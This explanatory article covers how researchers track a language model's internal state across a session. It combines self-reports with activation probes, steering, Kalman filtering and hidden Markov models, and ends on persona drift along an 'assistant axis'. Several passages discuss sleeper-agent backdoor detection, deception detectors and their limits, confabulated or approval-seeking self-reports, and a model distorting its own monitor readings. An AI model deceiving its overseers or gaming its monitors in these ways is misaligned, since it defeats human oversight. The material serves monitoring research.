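# Tracking an AI model's internal state across a session from noisy self-reports and probes

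## Internal states, probes and self-reports

A large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece, can change how it behaves during a long conversation. It may start as a level-headed assistant and then adopt another persona, become effusive, or begin to state guesses with confidence. Researchers describe these as changes in the model's internal state, a property of its processing that affects its behaviour and that they cannot observe directly and have to infer. The term is purely functional, so a model in a "sad" state is one whose processing makes sad-sounding output more likely, whether or not it feels anything.

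Evidence about a model's internal state comes from self-reports, which are what the model writes about itself, and from probes, which compute scores from the numbers inside the network. A single reading of either kind is unreliable, so tracking a state means collecting many readings over a session and estimating what the state probably was at each turn. A session is one continuous conversation or one run of an AI agent on a task, and a turn is one input and the model's response to it.

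*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) gives three reasons for comparing models' ratings of their own moods with measurements of their internals. The first is AI safety, where researchers hope for early warning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses detectors that could predict strategic deception without necessarily needing deceptive behaviour as evidence. The second is interpretability, where researchers study what networks compute internally and would like to use self-descriptions as a convenient instrument. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, anyone can ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's weights. The third is model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that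 matter morally. People concerned with it want to know whether a report of distress corresponds to anything inside the model.

### One turn, two signals

Suppose a user writes that the landlord has raised the rent again, and the model answers. Software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the result. Both add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it standing, so that, in simplified form,

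h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output.

This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any layer are called activations. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete.

The turn has now produced text and, for each token, a vector of activations at each layer. A probe scores the activations. The text may contain a self-report, either unprompted ("happy to help") or in answer to a question. Martorell, for instance, added a message asking the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9 and to output only the number. A self-report in this form is called a rating. The model generates the digit as it does every other token, as a probable continuation of the conversation and the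 question. Getting a rating therefore requires running the model further, on text that now includes a question about happiness, and the question may change the state being measured. This effect is known as reactivity.

### Building a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method of training a classifier to predict a property from a model's internal representations. Early probes predicted linguistic properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. For a mood or a persona, a single direction in activation space often works as the probe.

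To find a direction for a concept such as happiness, researchers collect responses that show the concept and responses that show its opposite, in this case happy and sad ones. They record the activations at some layer for both groups, average each group, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. The difference is a vector that points from "sad" to "happy". To score new text, they take the dot product of its activations with that vector, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), the further the activations lie along the direction, the more the input exhibits the concept.

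This calculation is easy to do by hand with two numbers per vector instead of thousands. Suppose the happy average is (5, 4) and the sad average is (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new token with activations (2, 3) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4. The happy average scores 6.4 and the sad average 1.4, so the halfway point is 3.9 and the new token falls slightly on the sad side. The 3.4 is hard to interpret without those reference points because the score has no unit and its zero is not neutral. For the same reason, a probe gives better support for "happier than last turn" than for "happy".

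Martorell used contrasting responses to find directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each turn's score is an average over five neighbouring layers and all the tokens of the model's latest response, taken before the rating question is added to the conversation.

A probe that separates happy from sad text with high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and the probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an extreme case from a synthetic test, in which a probe recovered a property from a sentence-encoding network well above chance even though the property was random noise with respect to the network's task. A model can also use information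 that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, the patches that showed the objects influenced the answer, but a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from those patches accurately, although they no longer influenced the answer.

One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy. This identifies a probe that succeeds because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

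Some uses of a probe don't require an answer to that question. An alarm, for example, only has to go off at the right moments. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The detector used a direction derived from simple contrast pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100.

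### Steering as a causal check

Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. While the model runs, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the steering strength. If the behaviour then changes as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, shifted a model's activations along directions built from true and false statements. In a replication, *MURANO* (2026) added the mean difference between the two sets of activations, at layer 14 of a LLaMA-2 model, to the activations for false statements. This moved the model's scores by 0.88 of the normal gap between false and true statements. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements moved the scores by 0.98 of the gap. The original figures were 0.85 and 0.97, so the result looks solid.

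Probes with similar accuracy can differ in their causal effects. Marks and Tegmark compared the mean difference with two other ways of finding a direction, including logistic regression, which fits the boundary that best separates labelled examples. All three classified statements about equally well, but the mean difference had the larger causal effect in seven of eight conditions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features closest to a truth probe's direction are not necessarily the ones the model uses, and concluded that only intervention can identify those.

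A direction's accuracy as a probe may not predict how well it works for steering. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from likely and unlikely text. It classified true and false statements poorly, but steering with it worked surprisingly well. Steering evidently changed something that affects the answer, though "truth" may be the wrong name for it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports roughly the opposite case in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A general direction predicted truth across subject areas, but intervening along it had on average the reverse of the expected effect (−0.07 on a log-probability scale, compared with +0.05 for directions specific to one area). These effects are small, but they fit the paper's suggestion that a direction can be good enough for monitoring without being good for control.

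Steering can also test self-reports. If steering a model towards "happy" raises its rating of its own happiness, the rating depends at least partly on something inside the model. Martorell makes this dependence a condition for counting a rating as introspection.

### What stands behind a self-report

There is no general reason to expect a model's statements about itself to be accurate. Its training favours fluent, plausible text, and the training data are full of people describing their feelings and reasons, so a model can produce a convincing account unconnected to its own computation. Barez and colleagues call this confabulation. They also warn that reports change with the wording of the question, that stated confidence can be higher than accuracy justifies, and that a model optimised for user approval may produce the explanations users find satisfying.

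*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for reports that match what the model does and also arise from the process they describe. In its experiments, models learned to make a certain kind of decision much earlier in training than they learned to describe faithfully how they made it. At one checkpoint, decision performance was 0.92 and faithfulness had risen sharply to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself. So accurate self-description can emerge without training for it, at least on a narrow task, but good performance on the task doesn't show that the model can describe itself accurately.

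Apparent successes at introspection need checking against simpler explanations. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to sort inputs by labels derived from their own activations, which looks like introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gave the same task to probes that saw only layer 0, the input before the network has processed it. For one type of label, these probes matched or beat the models, so the models could have done the task using features of the text that any outside reader could pick up.

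### Noise, bias and the missing ground truth

These readings can contain both noise and bias, and averaging reduces only the noise. Suppose a model's wellbeing is truly 5 on the 0–9 scale and five ratings come back as 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3. Individual ratings are off by up to two points, but their mean is 5. This scatter is noise, and averaging more independent readings reduces its effect. Now suppose training has given the model a cheerful manner that adds two points to every answer. The ratings become 6, 8, 7, 9 and 5, with a mean of 7. This shift is bias. It can't be detected from the ratings alone, because their scatter is the same as before, and a thousand more ratings would still average about 7.

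Repeated readings are more informative when their errors are independent. If the software always picks the most probable digit, the same question at the same point in a conversation returns the same digit every time, so asking it ten times gives no more information than asking once. Rewording the question helps more, because different wordings need not share the same error. Probes have biases too. For example, a probe that responds partly to formal language will shift every score in a formal conversation in the same direction. A constant bias does little harm if the goal is only to detect change, since a fall from 7 to 4 is still three points if both scores are shifted equally. A bias that drifts during the session is much worse, because it changes the scores just as a real change of state would.

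Measuring a bias requires an independent standard to compare the readings with, and most internal states have none. Smith and colleagues make this argument about deception. Evaluating a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which they say researchers currently lack. They add that the proposed workarounds are valuable but seem insufficient alone. The sleeper-agent result avoids this problem because the experimenters had planted the behaviour, unlike an ordinary mood, and knew which inputs would trigger it.

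The remaining option is to check one imperfect signal against another, such as a rating against a probe or a probe against behaviour. Agreement is some evidence that both signals track the model's state, but it can have a common cause outside that state. In a conversation about a bereavement, the probe may score low because the text is sad, and the model may give a low rating because a low number suits the conversation. Martorell concedes that the probes may measure something closer to expressed affect than a state independent of the conversation. Disagreement is even harder to use because it does not show which signal is wrong.

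Researchers can partly check self-reports by imposing an internal state themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden activations while holding the visible text fixed, then compared reports from altered and unaltered runs. The experimenters knew whether and where they had intervened, and the text gave no clue to the intervention. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which ran similar tests on eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, acknowledges that success or failure with imposed changes is only indirect evidence about ordinary computation.

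### The precedent of experience sampling

Psychologists have much the same difficulty with people, whose moods also can't be checked against an outside standard. One of their responses is experience sampling, in which participants rate their current thoughts and feelings at many moments of daily life. In *Putting a Hold on the Downward Spiral of Paranoia*, a trial of mindfulness therapy, each participant wore a wristwatch that beeped at an unpredictable moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks a day for six days. Participants filled in 7-point scales straight after each beep, giving up to 60 sets of ratings per person in one study period.

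A single questionnaire at the end of the week would take far less effort, but it would depend on memory. People reconstruct what they felt and make errors confidently, which *Developing Valid and Feasible Measures of Sexual Consent for Experience Sampling Methodology* gives as a main reason for asking in the moment. *Examining the use of experience sampling methods in sport psychology research* likewise attributes the method's reliability to limiting recall bias. Repeated ratings also even out chance error and show how a person varies from one occasion to the next. There is a trade-off between these last two benefits, because averaging all 60 ratings gives the steadiest figure for the week but erases every rise and fall within it. Repetition also does not correct a constant bias, such as that of a participant who always rates their mood one point too high.

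Researchers can question a language model about any turn of a conversation without affecting the original, which psychologists cannot do with a person. They copy the conversation up to that turn and ask the question in the copy, a procedure called measurement replay. Martorell first generated 40 complete ten-turn conversations, then asked the model for ratings at every turn. Each time, the model saw only the conversation up to that turn and one question, never an earlier rating. This yielded 400 ratings for each concept.

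## How repeated noisy readings are combined

Suppose a model's last four happiness ratings in a session were 5, 6, 4 and 8. The 8 may reflect a change in the model's state, or it may just be noise. The weight it should get depends on how much the state usually changes between turns and how noisy a single rating is.

### A model with two variances

The simplest model containing both quantities has two lines:

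state(t) = state(t−1) + step, where the step has variance Q

reading(t) = state(t) + noise, where the noise has variance R.

The example used from here on has Q = 1 and R = 6 on the 0–9 happiness scale, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A variance is an average squared deviation, so its square root gives the size of a typical deviation. The state therefore moves by about one point per turn, and a single rating is off by about √6, or 2.4 points.

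Statisticians call the first line a random walk and the pair a state-space model. The step is random only in the sense that the model doesn't explain it. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), which builds a model of this kind into a language model's architecture, likewise uses noise terms to represent uncertainty and unmodelled effects such as missing context, without implying that language is intrinsically random. For example, a user's insult at turn 6 isn't random, but it counts as part of the step if nobody has modelled it.

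A richer model would include the insult. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes one for conversations in which the user's inputs are given. In that model, the text of a finished turn is evidence about the state that produced it and also helps determine the next state. The two-line model omits this influence on the next state, so Q has to be larger to account for it.

The readings also don't determine the state's scale. In *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) recall a classic result of linear system theory. When the state is a single number, the result means that multiplying it by any nonzero factor, and adjusting the rest of the model to match, produces readings with exactly the same statistics. The usual solution is to express everything in the units of one of the readings, here rating points.

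### The Kalman update

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction.

The prediction leaves the estimate where it was, because a random step is as likely to go up as down. The uncertainty grows, however. If P is the variance of the estimate's error after the last turn, then the variance just before the new reading is

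P⁻ = P + Q.

The correction moves the estimate part of the way towards the new reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

The fraction K is called the gain. The error of the new estimate is (1−K) times the prediction's error plus K times the reading's noise. Since these are independent, their variances add up to (1−K)²P⁻ + K²R. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the gain with the smallest error,

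K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R),

and putting this value back in leaves a variance of (1−K)P⁻. No other linear combination of the readings does better, and if the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, no other method of any kind does, as Sattar and colleagues note.

After enough turns, each reading removes as much variance as the next step adds, and K stops changing. In this steady state P⁻ = (1−K)P⁻ + Q. Substituting for K and rearranging gives P⁻² − QP⁻ − QR = 0, and the positive solution is

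P⁻ = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR))/2.

With Q = 1 and R = 6, the square root is 5, so P⁻ = 3, K = 3/9 = 1/3, and the remaining variance is 2. The estimate is typically off by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for a single rating. An estimate of 5 would move a third of the way toward the rating of 8, to 6.

Noisier ratings get less weight. In an example from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Q = 1 and R = 25, so the gain is only 0.18 and the same 8 would move the estimate from 5 to about 5.5. The gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances. In *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) write this ratio as q = Q/R and get K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2, which is again 1/3 for q = 1/6.

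The gain K starts higher than its steady value. With no prior information about the state, the filter's first estimate equals the first rating (K = 1), and K then falls to 0.54, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.35 at turns 2 to 5. Under standard conditions K converges exponentially to its steady value, but these early turns are still a fair part of a ten-turn session.

On a turn without a reading, the filter skips the correction and lets the variance grow by Q. After two such turns in the example, the variance just before the next rating is 2 + 3 = 5. The gain rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, so the filter gives the old estimate less weight than it would give a fresh one.

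### Adding a probe

Suppose a probe also scores every turn, with a noise variance of 3 and errors independent of the rating's. Before combining the two, the analyst has to convert the score into rating points. If one point of happiness raises the raw score by b, the analyst subtracts the score that corresponds to zero happiness and divides by b, which divides the noise variance by b².

The best weights for independent readings are proportional to one over their variances. The rating therefore gets 1/3 of the weight and the probe 2/3. The variance of the combined reading follows from

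1/R = 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, so R = 2.

Putting R = 2 into the steady-state formulas gives P⁻ = 2, K = 1/2 and a remaining variance of 1. Suppose the rating is 8 but the probe score corresponds to 5. The combined reading is 6, which moves a previous estimate of 5 to 5.5. The rating alone would have moved it to 6.

So adding the probe halves the variance. Adding the rating to the probe reduces it much less, from 1.3 to 1. An analyst who already has the probe has to decide whether that reduction is worth the trouble of asking for a rating and the risk that the question disturbs the state.

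### The exponential moving average

Once the gain has settled, the filter's rule becomes

new estimate = (1−K) × old estimate + K × reading.

This is an exponential moving average (EMA), whose weight on the newest reading is usually written α. The steady Kalman filter is an EMA with α = K. With K = 1/3, the estimate is 1/3 of the latest rating, plus 2/9 of the one before, 4/27 of the one before that, and so on, with each weight two thirds of the previous one. Some deployed probes apply the same formula to scores from successive tokens.

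According to QuantEcon, the economist Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income with an EMA, mainly because it seemed plausible. In 1960, John Muth asked what kind of series would make the EMA optimal and found that it was a random walk observed with noise. His result can also be used to check an α chosen by feel. An α of 1/3 is right when the variance of the state's steps is 1/6 of the noise variance, while an α of 0.1 is right when it is only 1/90, which means the state hardly moves.

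*Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) notes that for evenly spaced readings, the EMA and the Kalman filter agree in the long run, but the EMA is simpler and the Kalman filter also estimates its own uncertainty. Early in a session, however, they differ. An EMA that starts from the first rating and uses α = 1/3 throughout gives the second rating a weight of 0.33, while the Kalman filter gives it 0.54, so an odd first rating affects the EMA for too long. Dividing by the sum of the weights so far corrects this, though slightly too much, by raising the second rating's weight to 0.6. Donker van Heel and Shephard compare this corrected average with the Kalman filter and find the largest and most persistent differences when the state moves slowly relative to the noise.

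An analyst who studies a session after it has ended can also use the later readings. Donker van Heel and Shephard define an average for this purpose, with weights that decrease in both directions from the turn being estimated. In the example, that turn's own rating gets 1/5 of the weight and each neighbouring rating gets 2/15, and the remaining variance drops from 2 to 1.2. A live monitor can't use this average because the later turns haven't happened yet.

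### What smoothing costs

Any smoothing delays the response to a real change. An EMA covers 1 − (1−α)^k of a sudden jump in k turns. Suppose a model's happiness drops from 8 to 2 and stays there. With α = 1/3 and no noise, the estimate is 6 after one turn, 3.8 after three and 2.8 after five.

What the delay buys is less noise. Let V be the variance of the average around a constant state. Each update multiplies the old error by (1−α) and adds α times fresh noise, so V = (1−α)²V + α²R, and therefore

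V = R × α/(2−α).

For α = 1/3 that is a fifth of R, or 1.2. The filter's remaining variance was 2, and the other 0.8 comes from lag, because a wandering state keeps moving away from an average of its past. The table splits the error this way for several values of α, all with Q = 1 and R = 6.

| α | Jump covered after 1 / 3 / 5 turns | Variance from noise | Variance from lag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
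| 0.1 | 10% / 27% / 41% | 0.32 | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| 1/3 | 33% / 70% / 87% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 50% / 88% / 97% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 (no smoothing) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |

A chart made with α = 0.1 would look smooth and convincing, but its total error is more than twice the minimum, and nearly all of that error is lag. Near the best value, the exact choice of α matters little. Raising it from 1/3 to 1/2 increases the total error only from 2.00 to 2.33.

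Engineers often describe the delay by a time constant. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes*, derive this constant from the gain K as −1/ln(1−K) readings, or about 2.5 readings for K = 1/3. Greg Stanley and Associates, an engineering consultancy, report that the filter's output covers 86% of a jump after two time constants and 95% after three. They add that chaining several filters removes more fast noise but adds more lag.

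Steady trends cause a different error. If happiness falls by one point every turn, an EMA with α = 1/3 ends up two points too high and stays there while the fall continues. Qin and colleagues, who estimate the changing rate of events such as nerve impulses, reduce this lag by having the filter track both the level and how fast it is changing. That version would suit a model that became steadily more effusive over twenty turns.

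Jumps are harder to accommodate, because the random walk assumes that the state moves a little at every turn, whereas a persona may hold for thirty turns and then flip. A small Q makes the filter slow to register the flip, and a large Q makes its estimate jittery during the thirty quiet turns. Chen and Elsayed address a related problem in industrial process control, where a level shifts in small, occasional steps that are hard to distinguish from noise, and they propose a value of α for that case. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) point out in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that, in data streams generally, a new pattern has to remain stable for some time before a method can tell it from noise. No choice of α removes this delay, and cumulative sums, which add up small deviations until they reach a threshold, need that time as well.

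### Where Q and R come from

The readings contain some information about Q and R, which the analyst isn't given. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, works with the change from each reading to the next. Each change contains one step of the state, plus the new reading's noise minus the old reading's, so its variance is Q + 2R. Two neighbouring changes share the reading between them, whose noise is added in one and subtracted in the other, so their covariance is −R. In the example, the variance would be 13 and the covariance −6. Working backwards from these values gives R = 6 and Q = 13 − 12 = 1.

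This works well on long records, but sessions are short. If the state didn't move at all, the correlation between neighbouring changes would be −0.5, and in the example it is −6/13, or −0.46. Ten turns yield nine changes, far too few to tell these values apart. Forty ten-turn conversations, as many as Martorell generated, yield 360 changes, but the standard error of the correlation is still about 0.04 by the usual large-sample formula, as large as the difference between the two values. More refined methods may do somewhat better, but an analyst should expect to choose Q partly by judgement and to check whether the conclusions hold under other choices.

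A network can also learn the filter without estimating Q and R. Sattar and colleagues prove that the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network, trained only to predict future readings from past ones, approximates the Kalman filter's estimates up to an undetermined scale. The approximation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of readings, so this method also needs far more data than one conversation supplies.

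The variances don't have to be constant, either. Qin and colleagues let both depend on the current level, so their filter smooths heavily when events are rare and lightly when they are frequent. For a model's turns, a filter could plausibly raise the measurement variance R after a two-word answer, because the probe score then averages over very few tokens.

### States that are on or off

Some internal states are better described as present or absent than as a level. For example, a model is either playing a deceptive persona or not, and a detector either raises an alarm at a given turn or does not. A hidden Markov model (HMM) suits such states. Ghojogh, Sepanj and Ghojogh (2026), in *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models*, show that it has the same structure in time as the random walk with noise. In both, the next state depends on the present one, and each reading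 depends only on the state at that moment. But the HMM has a fixed list of possible states, so its estimate is a probability for each state instead of a value with a variance.

Bayes' rule does the updating:

P(on | alarm) = P(alarm | on) × P(on) / P(alarm).

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 80% of the turns when the state is on and in 10% of the turns when it is off, and the state is on in 5% of turns. Out of 1,000 turns, the state is on in 50, which produce 40 alarms, and off in 950, which produce 95. After one alarm, the probability that the state is on is therefore 40/135, or about 30%. Most alarms are false, even though the detector seems fairly accurate, because the state is rare.

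If the alarms are independent and the state hasn't changed, 32 of the 40 true alarms and 9.5 of the 95 false ones repeat at the second turn. A second alarm therefore raises the probability that the first was true to 32/41.5, or about 77%. No alarm at the second turn would have lowered it to 9%.

Like the Kalman filter, the HMM makes a prediction before each update to allow for changes of state. Suppose an "on" state has a 19% chance of ending each turn and an "off" state has a 1% chance of turning on, which keeps the long-run share of "on" turns at 5%. Between the two alarms, the probability that the state is on then falls from 30% to 25%, and the second alarm raises it to 72%, rather than the 77% it would reach without the prediction step. A third turn with no alarm lowers it to 24%. Specialists call this procedure the forward pass, and Ghojogh and colleagues describe the Kalman filter as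 its continuous counterpart. For states that fit neither model, particle filters replace the formulas with a large set of weighted guesses.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

All of these calculations assume that each reading's error is independent of the others. If n readings have noise variance R and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

R × (ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

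The second part approaches zero as n grows, leaving ρR. Suppose an analyst asks a model to rate its happiness in ten different wordings at the same turn. Each answer has error variance R = 6, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because all ten answers depend on the same sad conversation. The average then has a variance of 3.3, compared with 0.6 if the errors were independent. More wordings could not bring it below 3, the variance of the average of two independent ratings.

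Shared errors cause a similar problem when a rating is combined with a probe. Suppose the variances are still 6 and 3, but the two errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each turn, perhaps because gloomy vocabulary affects both signals. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence still uses weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and a gain of 1/2. The filter's calculated remaining variance is still 1, but the true value is 1.31. The probe alone would have left 1.30, so the rating hasn't improved the estimate and has only made it look more precise than it is. With the correct weights, the rating would help a little, lowering the variance to 1.26.

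The effect can be large for alarms. If a detector fires falsely because the user is writing a novel about a con man, it will probably fire at the next turn too. If a false alarm repeats with a probability of 60% instead of 10%, and a true alarm repeats with a probability of 90%, then the probability that the state is on after two alarms in a row is 39%, not 77%. If the second alarm were certain to follow the first whether or not the state was on, the probability would stay at 30%, its value after the first alarm.

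Every smoother leaves a constant bias unchanged because its weights add up to one, and the filter's reported variance does not include that bias. With a remaining variance of 2 and a bias of 2 points, the average squared error is 2 + 2² = 6, the same as for a single unbiased rating. Combining the rating with a second signal that lacks the bias reduces the error: if the rating has a weight of 1/3, its 2-point bias shifts the combined estimate by only two thirds of a point. More readings of the same kind would also fail to expose deliberate distortion by a model that can influence its own readings.

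Combining signals also assumes that they measure the same thing. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested this over ten-turn conversations with 32 combinations of model and concept. Ratings changed significantly between the first and last turn in 26 combinations, and probe scores drifted significantly in 28, but the two did not drift together. Ratings rose on average for all four concepts, by 0.30 to 0.86 points, while probe scores rose only for impulsivity. The paper concludes that if the ratings reflect an internal state, it is mostly a different one from what the probes capture before the question is asked. A weighted average of the two would then have a small reported variance but no clear meaning. It would be more sensible to track them separately and treat a growing gap as a finding.

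A reading may not respond to the state at all. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected directions for pain and other emotions into the activations of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked them to report their state. The experiment covered 36 combinations of three model configurations, three wordings and four strengths, and in 35 of them the models never identified injected pain as pain. Reports made with the state re-applied gave the same category as reports made from the text alone in 98.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the configuration.

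Such a reading has the form a + b × state + noise, with b close to zero, whereas the simple model assumes b = 1. An analyst can't detect this from the reading's scatter. If a model answers "5" at every turn, an analyst who estimated R from the scatter would get a value near zero and give the ratings almost all the weight, when they should get none. To find b, the analyst has to change the state by a known amount, for instance by steering, and measure how far the reading moves. Small models with injected emotions may be an unfavourable case, so b could well be larger elsewhere, but it needs to be measured for each model and each question before the rating is used in the filter.

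## What a model carries from one turn to the next

Averaging over turns helps only if the state at one turn resembles the state at the next. If a model's happiness typically moved by six points per turn instead of one (Q = 36 instead of 1), the Kalman gain in the earlier example would rise from 1/3 to 0.87, and the estimate would be little more than the latest rating. We have to find by experiment how much of a language model's state persists, but its architecture limits the possible answers.

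### Where a state could be stored

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose weights stay fixed during a conversation and which keep no separate memory of it. They compute each new token from the context, which is all the text they have been given or have written so far. The software also caches some of the numbers that the attention modules computed for earlier tokens, to avoid computing them again. This cache holds no information that the text lacks, since the software could delete it after every turn and rebuild it from the text with the same result, apart from rounding errors.

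A state persists if the text keeps producing it. Ten turns into a sad conversation, the context still contains the sad passages, including the model's own replies, and they affect each new token. Measurement replay works because a copy of the text reproduces everything the state depends on.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model can't reliably host the game if only the public conversation carries over between turns. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and tells the player which letters it contains. Suppose the answers so far fit both "card" and "cart", and the player guesses T. The host should say yes if the word is "cart" and no if it is "card". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability and can't be reliably right. The model may have written a word in its hidden reasoning, but the standard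 chat interfaces that the paper discusses discard this reasoning between turns.

The researchers tested this by copying games partway through, asking for the secret word in one copy, and asking about one candidate word in each of the others. Chat models without private memory failed to confirm one word and reject the rest, regardless of size. The paper also documents failures in the commercial chat products then running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the model private notes it could reread at each turn restored consistency.

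The proof applies to secrets that could have been different given the same transcript. A host that always picked "cart" could keep its secret, because it would arrive at the same word every turn. Moods and personas can persist in this way without being stored anywhere. An intention that the model never wrote down, and that doesn't follow from the text, can't persist this way. Agents that keep their reasoning or private notes in the context are different, because those notes are part of the text.

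### Tracking a login session

An informal experiment posted on an online forum tested whether a small model keeps track of something the text implies but never states. The transcripts simulated an AI agent using a login page. Writing required a login, three failed attempts locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the failure count. The session was always in one of six states: logged in; logged out with zero, one or two failures; locked; or "rule broken". No transcript named the state, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two.

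The model Qwen2.5-1.5B processed about 4,000 such sessions. After each event, a logistic-regression probe predicted the state from the model's activations. The experimenters knew the true state, as they would not with a mood, so they could count the probe's errors.

The probe was right 88.6% of the time. A classifier that saw only the transcript's words and their counts reached 76.9%, and always guessing the most common state gave 20%. The gap of almost 12 points between the probe and the classifier suggests that the model had already done part of the work of computing the state from the text, and that its activations held the result in a form a simple probe can decode. The activations contain no information about the state that is missing from the text, since the text determines the state completely and a few lines of code applying the rules would score 100%. A better text classifier would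 probably narrow the gap.

The more convincing test used positions where the same events in a different order, such as a login and a logout, would have led to a different state. A method that ignores order can score at most 60.4% there, and the probe scored 80.8%. An untrained network did much worse. The experimenters also trained probes on meaningless labels tied to the transcripts' phrasing, and found that probes on early layers could partly succeed by memorising templates. They therefore reported results from layer 18, although layer 4 had given the highest accuracy.

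The model did not seem to count, however. In the order-dependent cases, the probe correctly distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and 56% in a second test set whose prompts stated the rules. Its readings also changed even when the true state did not. Immediately after a second failure, the probe was right 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe read "locked" instead. For accounts that were locked, accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96%.

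The post interprets this as the model becoming more certain of a lockout. The probe may instead have learned a pattern in the training sessions. Because a locked account stays locked, long uneventful stretches may have followed a lockout more often than they followed a second failure. The experimenters also trained two more probes on separate halves of the data. These agreed on only 34% of the cases that the first probe had got wrong, which the experimenters took as a sign that the model held no count at all, rather than a wrong one. That would explain the coin-flip accuracy, but it fits less well with a steady drift towards "locked".

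The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task and has not been peer reviewed. The model read the sessions but did not act in them, so the experiment can't show whether it would have used the state the probe decoded.

A login session changes completely in a single turn and then stays the same until the next event, so a hidden Markov model suits it better than an exponential moving average. But the readings drift. After a second failure, the early readings are mostly correct and the later ones are mostly wrong in the same direction. Even a hidden Markov model, if it treats the errors as independent, would do well for a turn or two and then wrongly assign a high probability to the account being locked.

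### The assistant axis

Personas are closer to what people usually want to monitor. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost", with five different instructions and 240 questions for each role. They used another model to remove answers that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations from the remaining answers to get one or two vectors per role, depending on how fully the model had played it.

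The main difference among these vectors was roughly how much the role resembled an assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the ordering was very similar in all three models. The assistant axis is the model's average activations when answering as itself minus its average activations over the roles it had fully adopted. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim a human biography or another identity, and stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

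Lu and colleagues tested how the persona moves in conversation by having three other models play the users. Each ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target models mostly stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them on AI consciousness. This happened with all three target models and all three simulated users. Real users might behave differently, and none of the target models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

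In another experiment, the model played one of the 275 roles in its first reply and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlations are only moderate partly because distance doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

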